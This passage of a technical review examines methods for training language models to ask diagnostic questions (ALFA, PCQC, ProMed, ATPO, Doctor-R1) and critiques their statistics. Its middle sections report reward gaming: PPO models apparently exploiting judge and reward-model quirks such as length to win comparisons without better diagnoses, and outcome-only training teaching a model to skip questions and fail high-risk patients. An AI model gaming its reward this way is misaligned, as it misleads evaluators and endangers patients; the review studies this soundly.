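| Answerability: the patient can be expected to know | Has he had a fever? | Is his thyroid hormone level high? |
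| Medical accuracy: it assumes nothing false | Did the sweating get worse after he started sertraline? | Sertraline stops people sweating, so did he miss a dose? |
| Diagnostic relevance: the answer could affect the diagnosis | Has he noticed any swollen glands? | Has he won any bodybuilding competitions? |
| Avoiding diagnostic bias: it doesn't assume one disease too early | Has anything else about his health changed? | This is an overactive thyroid, so his heart must be racing too, right? |

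Clarity, focus and answerability matter in any field, while the other three attributes are specific to medicine. None of the six attributes directly measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, which MedClarify is meant to calculate, though diagnostic relevance comes closest.

### From forum threads to 80,000 pairs

The questions come from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe health problems and anyone can reply. Moderators mark members who have proved their medical credentials. The team kept threads in which the first reply asked the patient a question, then used GPT-4o to extract the individual questions. This produced 17,425 threads with 24,263 questions.

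From these, the team chose 4,463 questions for training, 433 for checking progress during development and 620 for testing. It drew them evenly from eight groups defined by whether the writer was a verified expert, whether the thread reached a conclusion and whether the patient said thank you. The selection therefore included both stronger and weaker questions.

A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, then rewrote each question twice for each attribute, once to improve it and once to make it worse. Its instructions were to keep everything else the same. For clarity, for example, they recommended replacing "lately" with a specific period such as "in the past week". With the original, this gives three versions of the question and therefore three pairs: improved and original, original and worsened, and improved and worsened. The number of training pairs is

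4,463 × 6 × 3 = 80,334

GPT-4o then ranked the three versions on that attribute. The team dropped every pair that GPT-4o ranked in the wrong order, which removed 13.9% of the training and development pairs and left 69,141 for training.

Pairs of improved and worsened questions almost always passed (96.0%), but only 78.6% of the pairs of original and worsened questions did. For accuracy, answerability and clarity, GPT-4o did not prefer the person's original question to the worsened one about 30% of the time. Some of the originals may have been so poor that they were hard to make worse. GPT-4o may also have preferred the polished style of another language model. If so, a model trained on the remaining pairs would learn style as well as substance from some of them.

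### Learning from pairs: DPO

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model examples to imitate but does not show it what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of questions and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

The main version of ALFA uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) sets out in full:

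loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the patient's post, *y*⁺ is the better question and *y*⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training would write a given question, and π₀ is that probability before this training began. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a larger *β*, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays closer to its starting point. ALFA used *β* = 2.

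At the start of training, the probabilities of the two questions have not changed, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the better question 1.5 times as likely as before and the worse one half as likely. The difference in brackets becomes log(1.5 / 0.5) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Multiplying by 2 gives 2.20, σ(2.20) is 0.90, and the loss falls to 0.11.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two questions, so a model can learn from a pair in which neither question is very good, as long as one is better.

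### Learning from a score: PPO

The team also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a second model, called a reward model, that learns from the same pairs to score any question. The question-asking model then writes new questions, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the question-asking model to get higher scores. PPO keeps each adjustment small and penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior.

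*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this kind of training as complex and unstable because it involves several models and constant sampling. The ALFA team tested DPO on models with 3 billion (3B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters, but had enough computing power to run PPO only on the 3B model.

PPO can discover good questions that are not in the training pairs. It can also discover questions that the reward model overrates.

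### Three ways to combine the attributes

Six attributes produce six sets of pairs, and the team combined them at three different stages.

- **Data:** put all the pairs together and train one model on them.
- **Reward models:** train one reward model per attribute, combine these, and train one question-writing model with the result. This works only with PPO.
- **Policies:** train six question-writing models, one per attribute, and merge them into a single model. "Policy" is the technical term for a model that chooses actions, in this case questions.

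The team's main version is the merged DPO model, and "ALFA" in the results below means that version unless otherwise specified.

### Two measures of success

The first measure is the question win-rate, the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge prefers the trained model's question to a baseline's. Each model writes one question in reply to a stored conversation. Nobody answers it, so the win-rate reflects only how good the question looks to the judge. HealthBench has the same limitation when it grades a single reply.

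The second measure is accuracy after an interview. OpenAI's o1 turned 302 test threads into multiple-choice cases. For each case, it extracted the patient's opening information and what the patient wanted to know, took the forum's conclusion as the correct answer, and wrote three wrong answers. Each case then ran in MediQ's interactive setup for up to 15 turns.

The systems differed only in MediQ's question generator. In all of them, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B model decided whether to keep asking questions and chose the final answer. ALFA therefore teaches a model what to ask but not when to stop asking.

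The answering model could not improve through training, which is a strength of the experiment. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that interactive scores can otherwise rise without any training in asking questions. When a 3B Llama model was trained only on the correct answers to MedQA cases, its interactive score rose from 30.8% to 42.8%, close to the 43.7% it reached after training on good interviews.

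The answer key is a weaker point. Nurses, physicians and other health workers checked 298 of the cases, and their majority choice matched the key in 88.6% of them. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The "correct" answers are also based on what someone on the forum concluded, since the patients' real diagnoses were usually not available.

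### Where the 56.6% comes from

The team's headline result is that ALFA reduced diagnostic errors by 56.6%. With the untrained 8B model writing the questions, accuracy was 72.52%. With ALFA, it was 88.08%. The error rate fell from 27.48% to 11.92%, and

(27.48 − 11.92) / 27.48 = 56.6%

An improvement this large on 302 cases is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other 8B results show how much of the improvement depended on ALFA.

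| Source of the questions (8B models) | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers out of 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.52 | 83 |
| Fine-tuned on people's questions from the forum | 85.08 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned on improved rewrites | 85.76 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 85.76 | 43 |
| ALFA | 88.08 | 36 |
| No questions needed: complete information | 86.75 | 40 |

ALFA removed 47 errors, but imitating the forum's questions alone had already removed 38 of them. The six attributes, the rewrites and the preference training together removed the other nine.

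Imitation may work so well partly because of how the team built the cases. The patient records contain only what patients wrote in their posts or in reply to questions on the forum. A model that learns what forum members usually ask therefore also learns what information the records are likely to contain. The untrained model might ask an equally sensible question and get no answer because the information isn't in the record. If so, some of the 56.6% comes from a good fit with r/AskDocs and would not carry over to other patients.

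Preference training did better than fine-tuning on the same material at both model sizes. The lead was larger for the 3B model, at 87.75% against 83.77%, a difference of 12 cases. These results support the team's claim that comparing better and worse questions adds something to imitation, but neither difference is large enough to establish it alone.

### Are six attributes better than one?

To test whether splitting quality into attributes helps, the team trained another model on pairs of questions that differed only in whether they were "good" or "bad" overall. The 8B version of ALFA beat this model by about 2.3 percentage points, or seven of 302 cases.

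The standard error of a score of 88.08% on 302 cases is

√(0.8808 × 0.1192 / 302) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

For the other model it is about 2.0 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(1.9² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The lead is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance.

Both models worked on the same cases, so the comparison is more precise than this estimate suggests. But a seven-case lead would still be convincing only if ALFA were right in nearly all the cases where just one model was right. If ALFA alone were right in eight cases and the other model alone in one, a standard paired test would give a probability of about 4% that a split at least that uneven would arise by chance. With nine cases against two, the probability would be 6.5%. The models probably disagree in more than 11 cases, since their questions and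 answers vary from run to run.

After filtering, the single attribute also had fewer training pairs: 12,939, less than a fifth of the 69,141 for the six attributes. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of pairs.

The paper also compares the two models' questions for a patient with severe vitamin D deficiency, who asks whether four injections of 300,000 units in four weeks are too much. The single-attribute model's question is "Are you getting it checked again in 8 weeks?", and ALFA's is "Was this the only issue that was found?" The team considers ALFA's question better because it looks for other causes of the patient's concern. That is reasonable, but a doctor worried about the dose might prefer the question about another blood test.

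### Questions that win without improving the diagnosis

The two measures disagree most clearly for the models trained with PPO.

| Version of ALFA | Question win-rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO, combined data | 68.55 | 85.01 |
| 3B, DPO, merged policies | 64.97 | 87.75 |
| 3B, PPO, combined data | 97.34 | 84.77 |
| 3B, PPO, combined reward models | 97.98 | 84.44 |
| 3B, PPO, merged policies | 64.84 | 86.75 |
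| 8B, DPO, combined data | 68.23 | 88.74 |
| 8B, DPO, merged policies | 65.13 | 88.08 |

Two of the PPO models won about 98% of their comparisons, yet led to fewer correct answers than models that won 65%. The drop from 87.75% to 84.44% is ten cases, or a little over one standard error, so the PPO models' questions may not have been worse for diagnosis. But a win rate 33 points higher brought no measurable gain in accuracy.

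The team suggests that the patient records are responsible. If a model asks a better question than anyone asked on the forum, the record doesn't contain the answer. This would explain the pattern in the table only if the PPO models received more refusals than the others. Counting refusals, as Meng and colleagues did, would test this.

The team's other explanation is that the answering model answers only 86.75% of questions correctly with complete information, which leaves little room for improvement. This could explain why a much better question-writer gains nothing, but not why it would score below that level.

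A third possibility is that the judge and the reward models overrate certain kinds of questions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how a model trained for a high score can learn to exploit quirks of the reward model instead of doing the task better. A preference for longer answers is a common quirk. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on preferences from another source.

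A PPO question about the sweating husband fits this explanation. It asks what the sweating feels like, whether the heat is intense or mild, and whether he sweats all over or only in certain places. This reads as attentive and thorough, but it is three questions in one. MediQ's main patient simulator returns at most two facts at a time, so a long question may get no more information than a short one. The question also doesn't cover his two medicines, although both can cause sweating.

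One example isn't enough to show that length caused the high win-rate, and the team had told the judge it used for filtering to ignore length. A direct test would compare PPO and DPO questions of the same length.

The way the team combined the attributes also matters. Merging six PPO models gave a win-rate of only 64.84%, so PPO alone does not produce the 98% win-rate. The team concludes that keeping the attributes separate for longer leads to better diagnoses. The 3B results fit this conclusion, but at 8B the model trained on combined data got two more cases right than the merged model.

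### Scoring higher than with complete information

The best system in the table answered 88.74% of cases correctly, more than the 86.75% the same answering model scored when given every fact. The team calls 86.75% an upper bound and suggests that exceeding it shows "emergent reasoning abilities", with the questions guiding the answering model's thinking.

The difference is six cases, or less than one standard error, so chance could explain it without any such ability. The 88.74% is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably partly luck.

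Questions could help in the way the team suggests, because a pointed question draws attention to the relevant fact. But in the original MediQ experiments, GPT-3.5 used the same facts less well when they came as a dialogue. Researchers could test this by giving the answering model the complete record together with ALFA's questions and seeing whether the questions still help.

A simpler conclusion is that this test is too easy to distinguish between good question-writers. Even the model that imitated the forum came within five cases of the score with complete information. The health workers also disagreed with the answer key in about 11% of cases, so near 88%, a higher score could mean better questions or closer agreement with o1's mistakes.

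### Which attributes matter most

The team also trained 3B models on all but one of the attributes, leaving out a different one each time, and others on only the three general attributes or only the three clinical ones.

| Attributes used (3B models) | Question win-rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Fewer correct cases than with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 64.97 | 87.75 | – |
| Without avoiding diagnostic bias | 62.58 | 81.79 | 18 |
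| Without medical accuracy | 63.95 | 84.11 | 11 |
| Without answerability | 64.60 | 84.11 | 11 |
| Without focus | 63.95 | 84.44 | 10 |
| Without diagnostic relevance | 63.39 | 84.44 | 10 |
| Without clarity | 62.74 | 85.10 | 8 |
| General attributes only | 62.90 | 81.79 | 18 |
| Clinical attributes only | 66.05 | 86.09 | 5 |

Every removal lowered accuracy, and the team concludes that all six attributes are important. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because every result is compared with the same score of 87.75%. If that score was a few cases too high by luck, all the others would look worse by comparison.

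Of the six attributes, avoiding diagnostic bias has the strongest evidence that it matters. Removing it lowered the score by 18 cases, about two standard errors. The model trained on only the general attributes got exactly the same score as the model missing just this one, although it also lacked medical accuracy and diagnostic relevance. But 18 cases is the largest of the six single-attribute differences, so it is the one most likely to be exaggerated by chance.

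The win-rates differ by at most 3.5 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the judge compared all 620 test questions. The differences are therefore weak evidence about which attribute matters most.

The model trained only on general attributes wrote clear, focused questions, but they were less relevant, and one suggested mononucleosis too early. The model trained only on clinical attributes sounded more professional but used medical terms that a patient might not understand. These terms do no harm in MediQ because the simulated patient is a language model. With real patients, clarity and answerability would probably matter more than they do in the table.

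Models learned from improved questions alone and from worsened questions alone, but training on all three kinds of pairs worked best, especially for the 3B model. Filtering out badly ranked pairs raised accuracy by about 2 points for both model sizes, which means six to seven more cases answered correctly.

### What health workers preferred

To check the judge, the team asked health workers to rank questions for 100 posts. Each worker ranked five questions per post, drawn from one human question and questions from five models. Twelve people had passed a screening test, and the roles the paper lists include four nurses, two pharmacists and two physicians.

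They also preferred the PPO model with combined reward models, which won 86.3% of its comparisons, so the high win-rate was not just due to the LLM judge. But human raters may share the judge's preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that length is a dominant influence on people's votes in large public comparisons of chatbots, though people and LLM judges respond to it differently.

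The health workers slightly preferred the single-attribute model to ALFA's main version. The team suggests that style may have influenced them. Neither the health workers' rankings nor the accuracy scores clearly show that six attributes are better than one.

The team reports a correlation of 0.99 between the judge's scores and the experts' and calls the judge a reliable proxy. But the correlation is between average scores for a handful of systems, one of which scored far above the rest, so it could be very high even if the judge often disagreed with experts about individual questions. Automatic measures of question quality don't always agree closely with experts. In *DIPSY* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric interviews, a different measure had a correlation of only 0.46 with experts' ratings.

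A comparison of human writers gives better support for the judge. Questions by verified experts won 50.5% of their comparisons with questions from five trained models, while questions by other forum members won 35.9%. The judge's choices apparently reflect some of what experts do better. The team also says its models are approaching expert quality, but these experts were writing quick replies on a forum, not interviewing patients in a clinic.

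### Do good attributes make a question useful?

ALFA assumes that a question with the right attributes will tend to elicit useful information. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption on another task. Its system drafts a clinical note or a list of billing codes from a recorded visit, asks a simulated clinician a question, and updates the draft. An LLM judge rated each question, and the researchers measured how much the draft improved.

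Across 21,309 questions, answerability correlated only weakly with improvement in the draft (0.023), and specificity had no significant correlation. Questions about more serious gaps did slightly better (0.052), and questions whose answers were already in the draft did slightly worse (−0.054). The best predictor was how confident the answer was (0.164), which can't be measured until the question has been answered. About 9% of the questions made the draft worse, often because the system rewrote it when the answer added nothing new.

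These results come from documentation, not diagnosis, and a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote, answered and rated the questions. A strong model may also write so few unclear questions that clarity and similar qualities hardly vary, in which case training on them would improve little. These qualities may matter more for the small models that ALFA trained.

Ding and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that judging questions one at a time can undervalue facts that matter only in combination. This applies to ALFA, because each of its comparisons concerns a single question, and also to MedClarify.

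Their own method rewards a question for the important facts it brings in. On interactive MedQA, it raised the accuracy of an 8B Llama model to 55.6%, compared with 52.6% after training on good interviews alone. Adding DPO to that training raised accuracy only to 52.8%, but their DPO compared whole interviews that ended in right or wrong answers, so this result does not show how ALFA's pairs would have performed. Clinicians and LLM judges also rated the best system's questions highest, so question ratings and accuracy can improve together.

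### Beyond the forum

The ALFA team also tested its 3B models on MedQA cases in the same interactive format. The six-attribute versions generally matched or beat the single-attribute model. This is useful evidence because the exam records do not depend on what forum members asked. But both kinds of model had learned from the forum, so the comparison does not show how much of the large gain over an untrained model would carry over to other cases.

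The team acknowledges several other limits. Someone has to choose the attributes by hand for each new field, and language models both wrote and checked the rewrites. The ratings are subjective, and some health workers said that none of the questions were good or that all were acceptable. All the health workers were in the United States. Forum posts differ from clinic visits because people write them at leisure and may never get a reply. The team presents ALFA as a technical contribution, not a tool for patients.

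Later researchers have moved from single replies to whole interviews. Like ALFA, *Doctor-R1* (2025) judges several qualities separately, but an evaluator scores each question during a consultation with a simulated patient, so training includes what the model's questions lead to. *PCQC* (2026) credits individual questions for their contribution to the diagnosis.

Other papers train models to decide when to ask and when to stop, a decision ALFA left to an untrained model. *Note2Chat* (2026) uses fine-tuning and preference training to teach a model to take a patient's history and end the conversation once it has enough information. *When and What to Ask*, by Zhao, Fang and Cheng, trains models to recognize when a request lacks important details or rests on a false belief, and to ask about it before answering. A question-writer trained with ALFA could be combined with either approach, but its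 effect would be harder to measure because the questions and the stopping rule would change at the same time.

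## PCQC: reinforcement learning that credits single questions

ALFA trains on judgments of how good a question looks before anyone has answered it, while reinforcement learning can use what happens afterwards. The doctor model interviews a simulated patient, gives a diagnosis and receives an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the diagnosis is right. *PCQC*, a method from a team at Peking University, adds question-level credit, a signal based on what each question's answer contributed.

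### Which question helped?

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ATPO*, give an example of a short consultation, reworded here:

> An eight-month-old boy keeps getting infections. The answer options are HIV and three inherited enzyme deficiencies. The model asks whether his mother had an HIV test during pregnancy, and learns that she tested negative. It then asks whether he has had a chest X-ray. The X-ray shows no thymus, an organ where immune cells mature. The model correctly chooses adenosine deaminase deficiency.

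Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The model would still earn 1 if it had wasted a third question on the boy's favorite toy. If it had asked the same two good questions but picked the wrong enzyme, it would earn 0, and training would discourage the questions along with the answer.

### How GRPO works

Many of these systems learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The method first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It has four steps:

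1. The doctor model interviews the same simulated patient several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the consultations differ.
2. Each consultation receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A program compares each reward with the others in the group:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. Training makes everything the model wrote in an above-average consultation more likely, and everything it wrote in a below-average one less likely.

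PPO, which the ALFA team also tried, normally trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

If the model diagnoses the boy correctly in one of four consultations, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The successful consultation gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = +1.5, and each of the others gets −0.5. The +1.5 applies to every word the model wrote in that consultation, including any question about toys.

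*VeriGate* (2026) describes this weakness and a second one. If all the consultations for a case succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that case.

Over many cases, training should still favor useful questions over useless ones, because useless questions appear about as often in failed consultations as in successful ones. But this takes many consultations. In the PCQC experiments, GRPO used 32 per case.

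### When an outcome reward cuts the interview short

Murphy and Saenz tested how such training affects the interview itself. They used MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, and three simulated tasks: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the dose of a blood thinner. Each simulated patient has a hidden level of risk and a set of findings that are present or absent. Because the researchers set all the probabilities, they could calculate the best policy exactly, including what to ask and when to stop.

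Each question costs 0.03 points, and the final action earns points that depend on the hidden risk:

score = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions

In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best policy asks four questions and starts emergency treatment, which scores 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. After training on the outcome alone, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, scoring 0.17.

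The table shows results on 60 new chest and abdominal cases. The fourth column gives the share of the 35 moderate-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 points of the best policy. The rows for trained models show averages of three training runs.

| Results from Murphy and Saenz | Score, all cases | Score, high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases with a near-best attempt | Questions per case |
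|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus credit for reducing uncertainty | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

Outcome-only training raised the average score while the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk cases. High-risk patients are so rare here that the average can rise even when the model does worse on them. If the score on each of the two high-risk cases fell from 0.83 to 0.17, the average would drop by 0.022, but asking one fewer question in every case would raise it by 0.03.

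The model in the third row was trained with an added reward for information. A program calculates how much each answer reduces the entropy of the hidden risk (MedClarify also uses entropy to measure uncertainty), then multiplies the total by a weight and adds it to the training reward. The scores in the table exclude this bonus. The model trained with the bonus did better on average and much better on moderate-risk cases. On high-risk cases it only got back to the level of the untrained model, and it still asked far fewer questions than the best policy, which averages 3.9.

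Murphy and Saenz call this method credit assignment, but it does not really credit single questions. If *H*₀ is the uncertainty at the start and *H*ₙ the uncertainty after the last answer, the reductions add up to

(*H*₀ − *H*₁) + (*H*₁ − *H*₂) + … + (*H*ₙ₋₁ − *H*ₙ) = *H*₀ − *H*ₙ

The bonus therefore depends only on how much uncertainty the whole interview removed, and GRPO again applies one number to everything the model wrote. A thorough interview earns a higher reward, but the question that made it thorough gets no more credit than the others.

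The weight matters a lot. In the dosing task, a useful question reduces the entropy by about 0.33 units, so its bonus is about 0.33 times the weight. The best policy asks roughly 2.8 questions.

| Weight in the dosing task | Bonus for a useful question | Cost of a question | Questions per case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 0 | 0.03 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
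| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.03 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

The model asked close to the right number of questions only when the bonus roughly matched the cost. Even then, it scored lower than with outcome-only training, so it could ask the right number without using the answers well. Asking questions can also add little to the score in this task, because the best policy scores only 0.075 points more than always choosing the same dose.

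In the prescription task, adding credit for single questions did not prevent a large drop in the model's score on high-risk cases. After learning from examples of careful questioning, the model scored 0.195 on these cases. Further training raised its average score but lowered its high-risk score to 0.032 with the outcome reward alone and to 0.043 with the added credit.

All the high-risk results are uncertain, because the 60 chest and abdominal cases include only two high-risk ones and the prescription and dosing results come from single training runs. The moderate-risk cases are better evidence that the credit helped. The patients are also very simple, since they always give correct yes-or-no answers. The researchers chose the value of each action themselves. The experiments show that an outcome reward can teach a model to ask too few questions, but not how often this would happen with realistic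 patients.

### Comparing questions at the same point

PCQC stands for Privileged Counterfactual Question Credit. "Privileged" refers to the hidden patient record, which the method uses during training, and "counterfactual" to questions that the model considered but did not ask. At each point where the doctor model asks something, the method works like this:

1. The doctor model writes four possible questions.
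2. A patient simulator answers all four from the hidden record.
3. A second language model, the scorer, reads the conversation so far plus one of the questions and its answer, and gives each answer option a probability. The probability of the correct option is that question's utility. The scorer is frozen, meaning that it does not change during training.
4. A program compares the four utilities:

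   credit = (utility − group mean) / group standard deviation

5. The first question and its answer stay in the conversation, which continues from there. Training makes questions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely, including the three that the model did not ask.

Here is how this might work for the boy with repeated infections. The utilities are invented.

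| Possible question | Utility | Difference from the mean of 0.50 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has he had a chest X-ray? | 0.70 | +0.20 | +1.41 |
| Was his mother tested for HIV? | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Does he sleep well? | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.71 |
| Do you have any pets? | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.71 |

The standard deviation is

√((0.20² + 0² + 0.10² + 0.10²) / 3) = √0.02 ≈ 0.141

and the X-ray question gets 0.20 / 0.141 ≈ +1.41. The HIV question gets no credit even if it made the right answer more likely, because it was only average for this group.

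Using the correct diagnosis has an advantage over measuring uncertainty, because a reply that makes the scorer confident in the wrong diagnosis reduces entropy but gets a low utility. MedClarify cannot use this signal because it chooses questions for patients whose diagnosis is not yet known. PCQC needs the answer key only during training.

The comparison can exaggerate small differences. Utilities of 0.402, 0.400, 0.399 and 0.399 would produce the same four credits as those in the table, although the differences are a hundred times smaller and could easily be noise. The method sets the credits to zero only when the standard deviation is below 0.0001. Like MedClarify, it would undervalue a question that helps only in combination with a later one.

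The scorer is given the question as well as the answer, so a question that names the right disease could raise its utility even if the patient cannot answer. Scoring each question again with its answer removed would show whether this happens.

Question credit applies only to the wording of a question, after the model has decided to ask one, so it does not directly train the model to decide when to stop. The model learns whether to ask or answer from the outcome reward, which PCQC keeps by running GRPO on four complete consultations per case.

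### Higher accuracy with one or two questions

The *PCQC* team compared its method with GRPO and with ATPO, the tree-search method of Cao and colleagues. All three methods used the same fine-tuned Qwen3-8B starting model and the same 14,256 training cases, and the model could ask up to nine questions. The team trained with each method three times. The cases are multiple-choice, and the doctor model sees the options throughout.

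| Accuracy (%), from *PCQC* | MedQA | MedicalExam | MedMCQA | iCRAFT-MD | Mean | Questions per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 46.69 | 52.67 | 41.23 | 57.55 | 49.54 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | 56.28 | 61.56 | 49.19 | 67.87 | 58.72 | 2.3 |
| ATPO | 56.70 | 61.11 | 50.12 | 67.63 | 58.89 | 1.2 |
| PCQC | 62.54 | 61.78 | 54.48 | 73.62 | 63.10 | 1.5 |

The MedQA cases come from MediQ's interactive version. The team used them to develop the method and to choose which saved version of each model to report, so this column is not an independent test. Without it, PCQC keeps most of its lead, averaging 63.3% against 59.5% for GRPO and 59.6% for ATPO.

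PCQC's lead is less certain on each test separately. The team compared one PCQC model with one model from each rival method, case by case, and the differences were statistically significant only on MedQA. On MedMCQA, the ATPO model in this comparison did slightly better than PCQC. On the 150 MedicalExam cases, PCQC's average lead over GRPO amounts to less than one case. The iCRAFT-MD result is more encouraging because a search found no close matches between its skin cases and the training data, but a lead of about six points there amounts to only eight cases.

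ATPO may also perform better than the table shows. Cao and colleagues reported 64.07% for their 8B model on the same MedQA cases, higher than PCQC's score. Their starting model was better, at 53.75%, and ATPO added about 10 points in both studies. But GRPO reached similar scores in both (57.92% and 56.28%), so the weaker starting model may not fully explain ATPO's lower score in the rerun. The studies also used different question limits and some different training settings. PCQC did better under shared conditions, but more careful tuning of ATPO could narrow the difference.

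PCQC does extra computing to credit each question, but one run still took only 70.6 GPU-hours, compared with 72.7 for GRPO, because PCQC needed four complete consultations per case instead of 32.

### What the extra credit adds

To find out which part of the method helps, the team trained versions that all used four consultations per case but different kinds of credit. The accuracies are averages over MedQA, MedicalExam and MedMCQA.

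| Training signal, from *PCQC* | Accuracy (%) | Questions per MedQA case |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 49.4 | 2.2 |
| Final answer, plus credit for the question asked | 54.2 | 2.1 |
| Final answer, plus credit for all four questions (PCQC) | 59.6 | 1.5 |

The first row is a weak baseline because four consultations are few for GRPO. With 32, GRPO averages 55.7% on these tests, which cuts PCQC's lead over outcome training from 10 points to about 4.

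Unlike PCQC, the method in the second row trains on only one question and compares that question's benefit with the benefits of questions put to other patients. Another version separated these two differences by calculating credit from all four questions at the same point but training only on the one the model asked. It scored 59.95% across all four benchmarks, against 63.02% for the matching PCQC run. Training on the unasked questions seems to add about 3 points, although each figure comes from a single run.

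The team also tested whether questions with high utility predict a correct diagnosis. At the start of each of 128 MedQA cases, the trained model wrote four questions, and the team continued the consultation eight times from each one. Consultations that started with the highest-utility question reached a correct diagnosis 65.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the average question (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.4 to 7.0 points).

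This supports the scorer, but it also suggests a limit on how much the first question can matter in these cases, because even choosing it with the help of the hidden record and the answer key gained only about 4 points. However, the model had already finished its training, so its four questions may all have been fairly good.

### Three other ways to give credit

ProMed, by Ding and colleagues, accounts for facts that help only in combination with others. It gives each fact in the record a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's success among its members. A program estimates this value by revealing the facts in many random orders and recording how much each one raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer.

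Suppose that, for the patient whose rash could come from a drug or a virus, the date of the rash and the date of the first dose are useless separately but raise the log-probability by 1 together. Whichever date comes second gets the whole gain. Averaged over both orders, each date gets 0.5, so a model that asks for either one earns credit. PCQC would give the first question no special credit.

ProMed converts these values into positive weights, so even a misleading fact has some positive weight. It rewards a question for the weight of the new facts it brings in, and divides part of the reward for a correct diagnosis among the questions in the same proportions.

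On interactive MedQA with the 8B Llama model, ProMed beat GRPO from the same starting point by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error. But on CMB, a Chinese exam collection, it scored 59.3% against GRPO's 51.4%. Removing either the Shapley weights or the division of the final reward lowered the MedQA score by only about 1 point, so those results alone do not show that either part is necessary.

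ATPO judges a question by where the consultation seems to be heading. The doctor model writes four possible replies, and a second network, called the critic, predicts the final reward after each. A question's credit is the change in that prediction:

credit = predicted reward after the answer − predicted reward before the question

If the prediction rises from 1.5 to 2.1, the credit is +0.6. Following every branch would take too much computation, so ATPO usually keeps all four only where the critic's predictions look unreliable or differ widely. Elsewhere it mostly continues with one branch chosen at random.

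In principle, the critic can value a question that prepares for a later one, which PCQC's scorer is not designed to do. The drawback is that credit depends on a network that is still being trained. Cao and colleagues found that ATPO beat a simpler tree search by 2.3 points on MedQA with the 8B model, and that its accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the patient simulator with a different model.

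*Doctor-R1* rewards the conversation and the diagnosis separately. After every turn, an LLM judge rates the doctor model on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, information gathering and empathy. A negative safety rating sets the reward for that turn to −1, regardless of the other ratings, and a negative rating for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. The final diagnosis receives a reward of 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 otherwise.

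Information gathering makes up only about 13% of the normal turn score, so the turn-by-turn reward mostly scores how well the doctor behaves. Consistent with this, removing the reward lowered the empathy score on MAQuE, a benchmark with simulated patients, from 93.8 to 63.2, but lowered the coverage of relevant questions only from 38.5% to 36.1%. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, so the reward may help diagnosis in ways that question coverage does not measure.

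### Are one or two questions a medical history?

PCQC asks only 1.5 questions per consultation. The physicians who interviewed MedRoundsQA's simulated patients took about seven turns, though they had no answer options to guide them. *PCQC* describes its 33% reduction in questions relative to GRPO as a gain in efficiency, but asking fewer is an advantage only if the omitted questions were unnecessary. ATPO asked even fewer questions and was less accurate.

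For these tests, many of them probably were. The model sees four or more options, and one question can return a decisive test result, as it did for the boy with no thymus. In a clinic, a doctor also asks about allergies, medicines and signs of danger. Those questions may be essential for safe treatment without affecting which option is correct, and PCQC would give them little or no credit. It is more accurate to say the model has learned to find the fact that separates the options.

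An experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that much of the gain from training depends on the answer options. They trained an 8B model with ProMed on CMB and tested it on MedQA. Training raised its score from 40.1% to 57.5% with options, but only from 20.4% to 25.4% without them. It would be useful to run the same test on PCQC.

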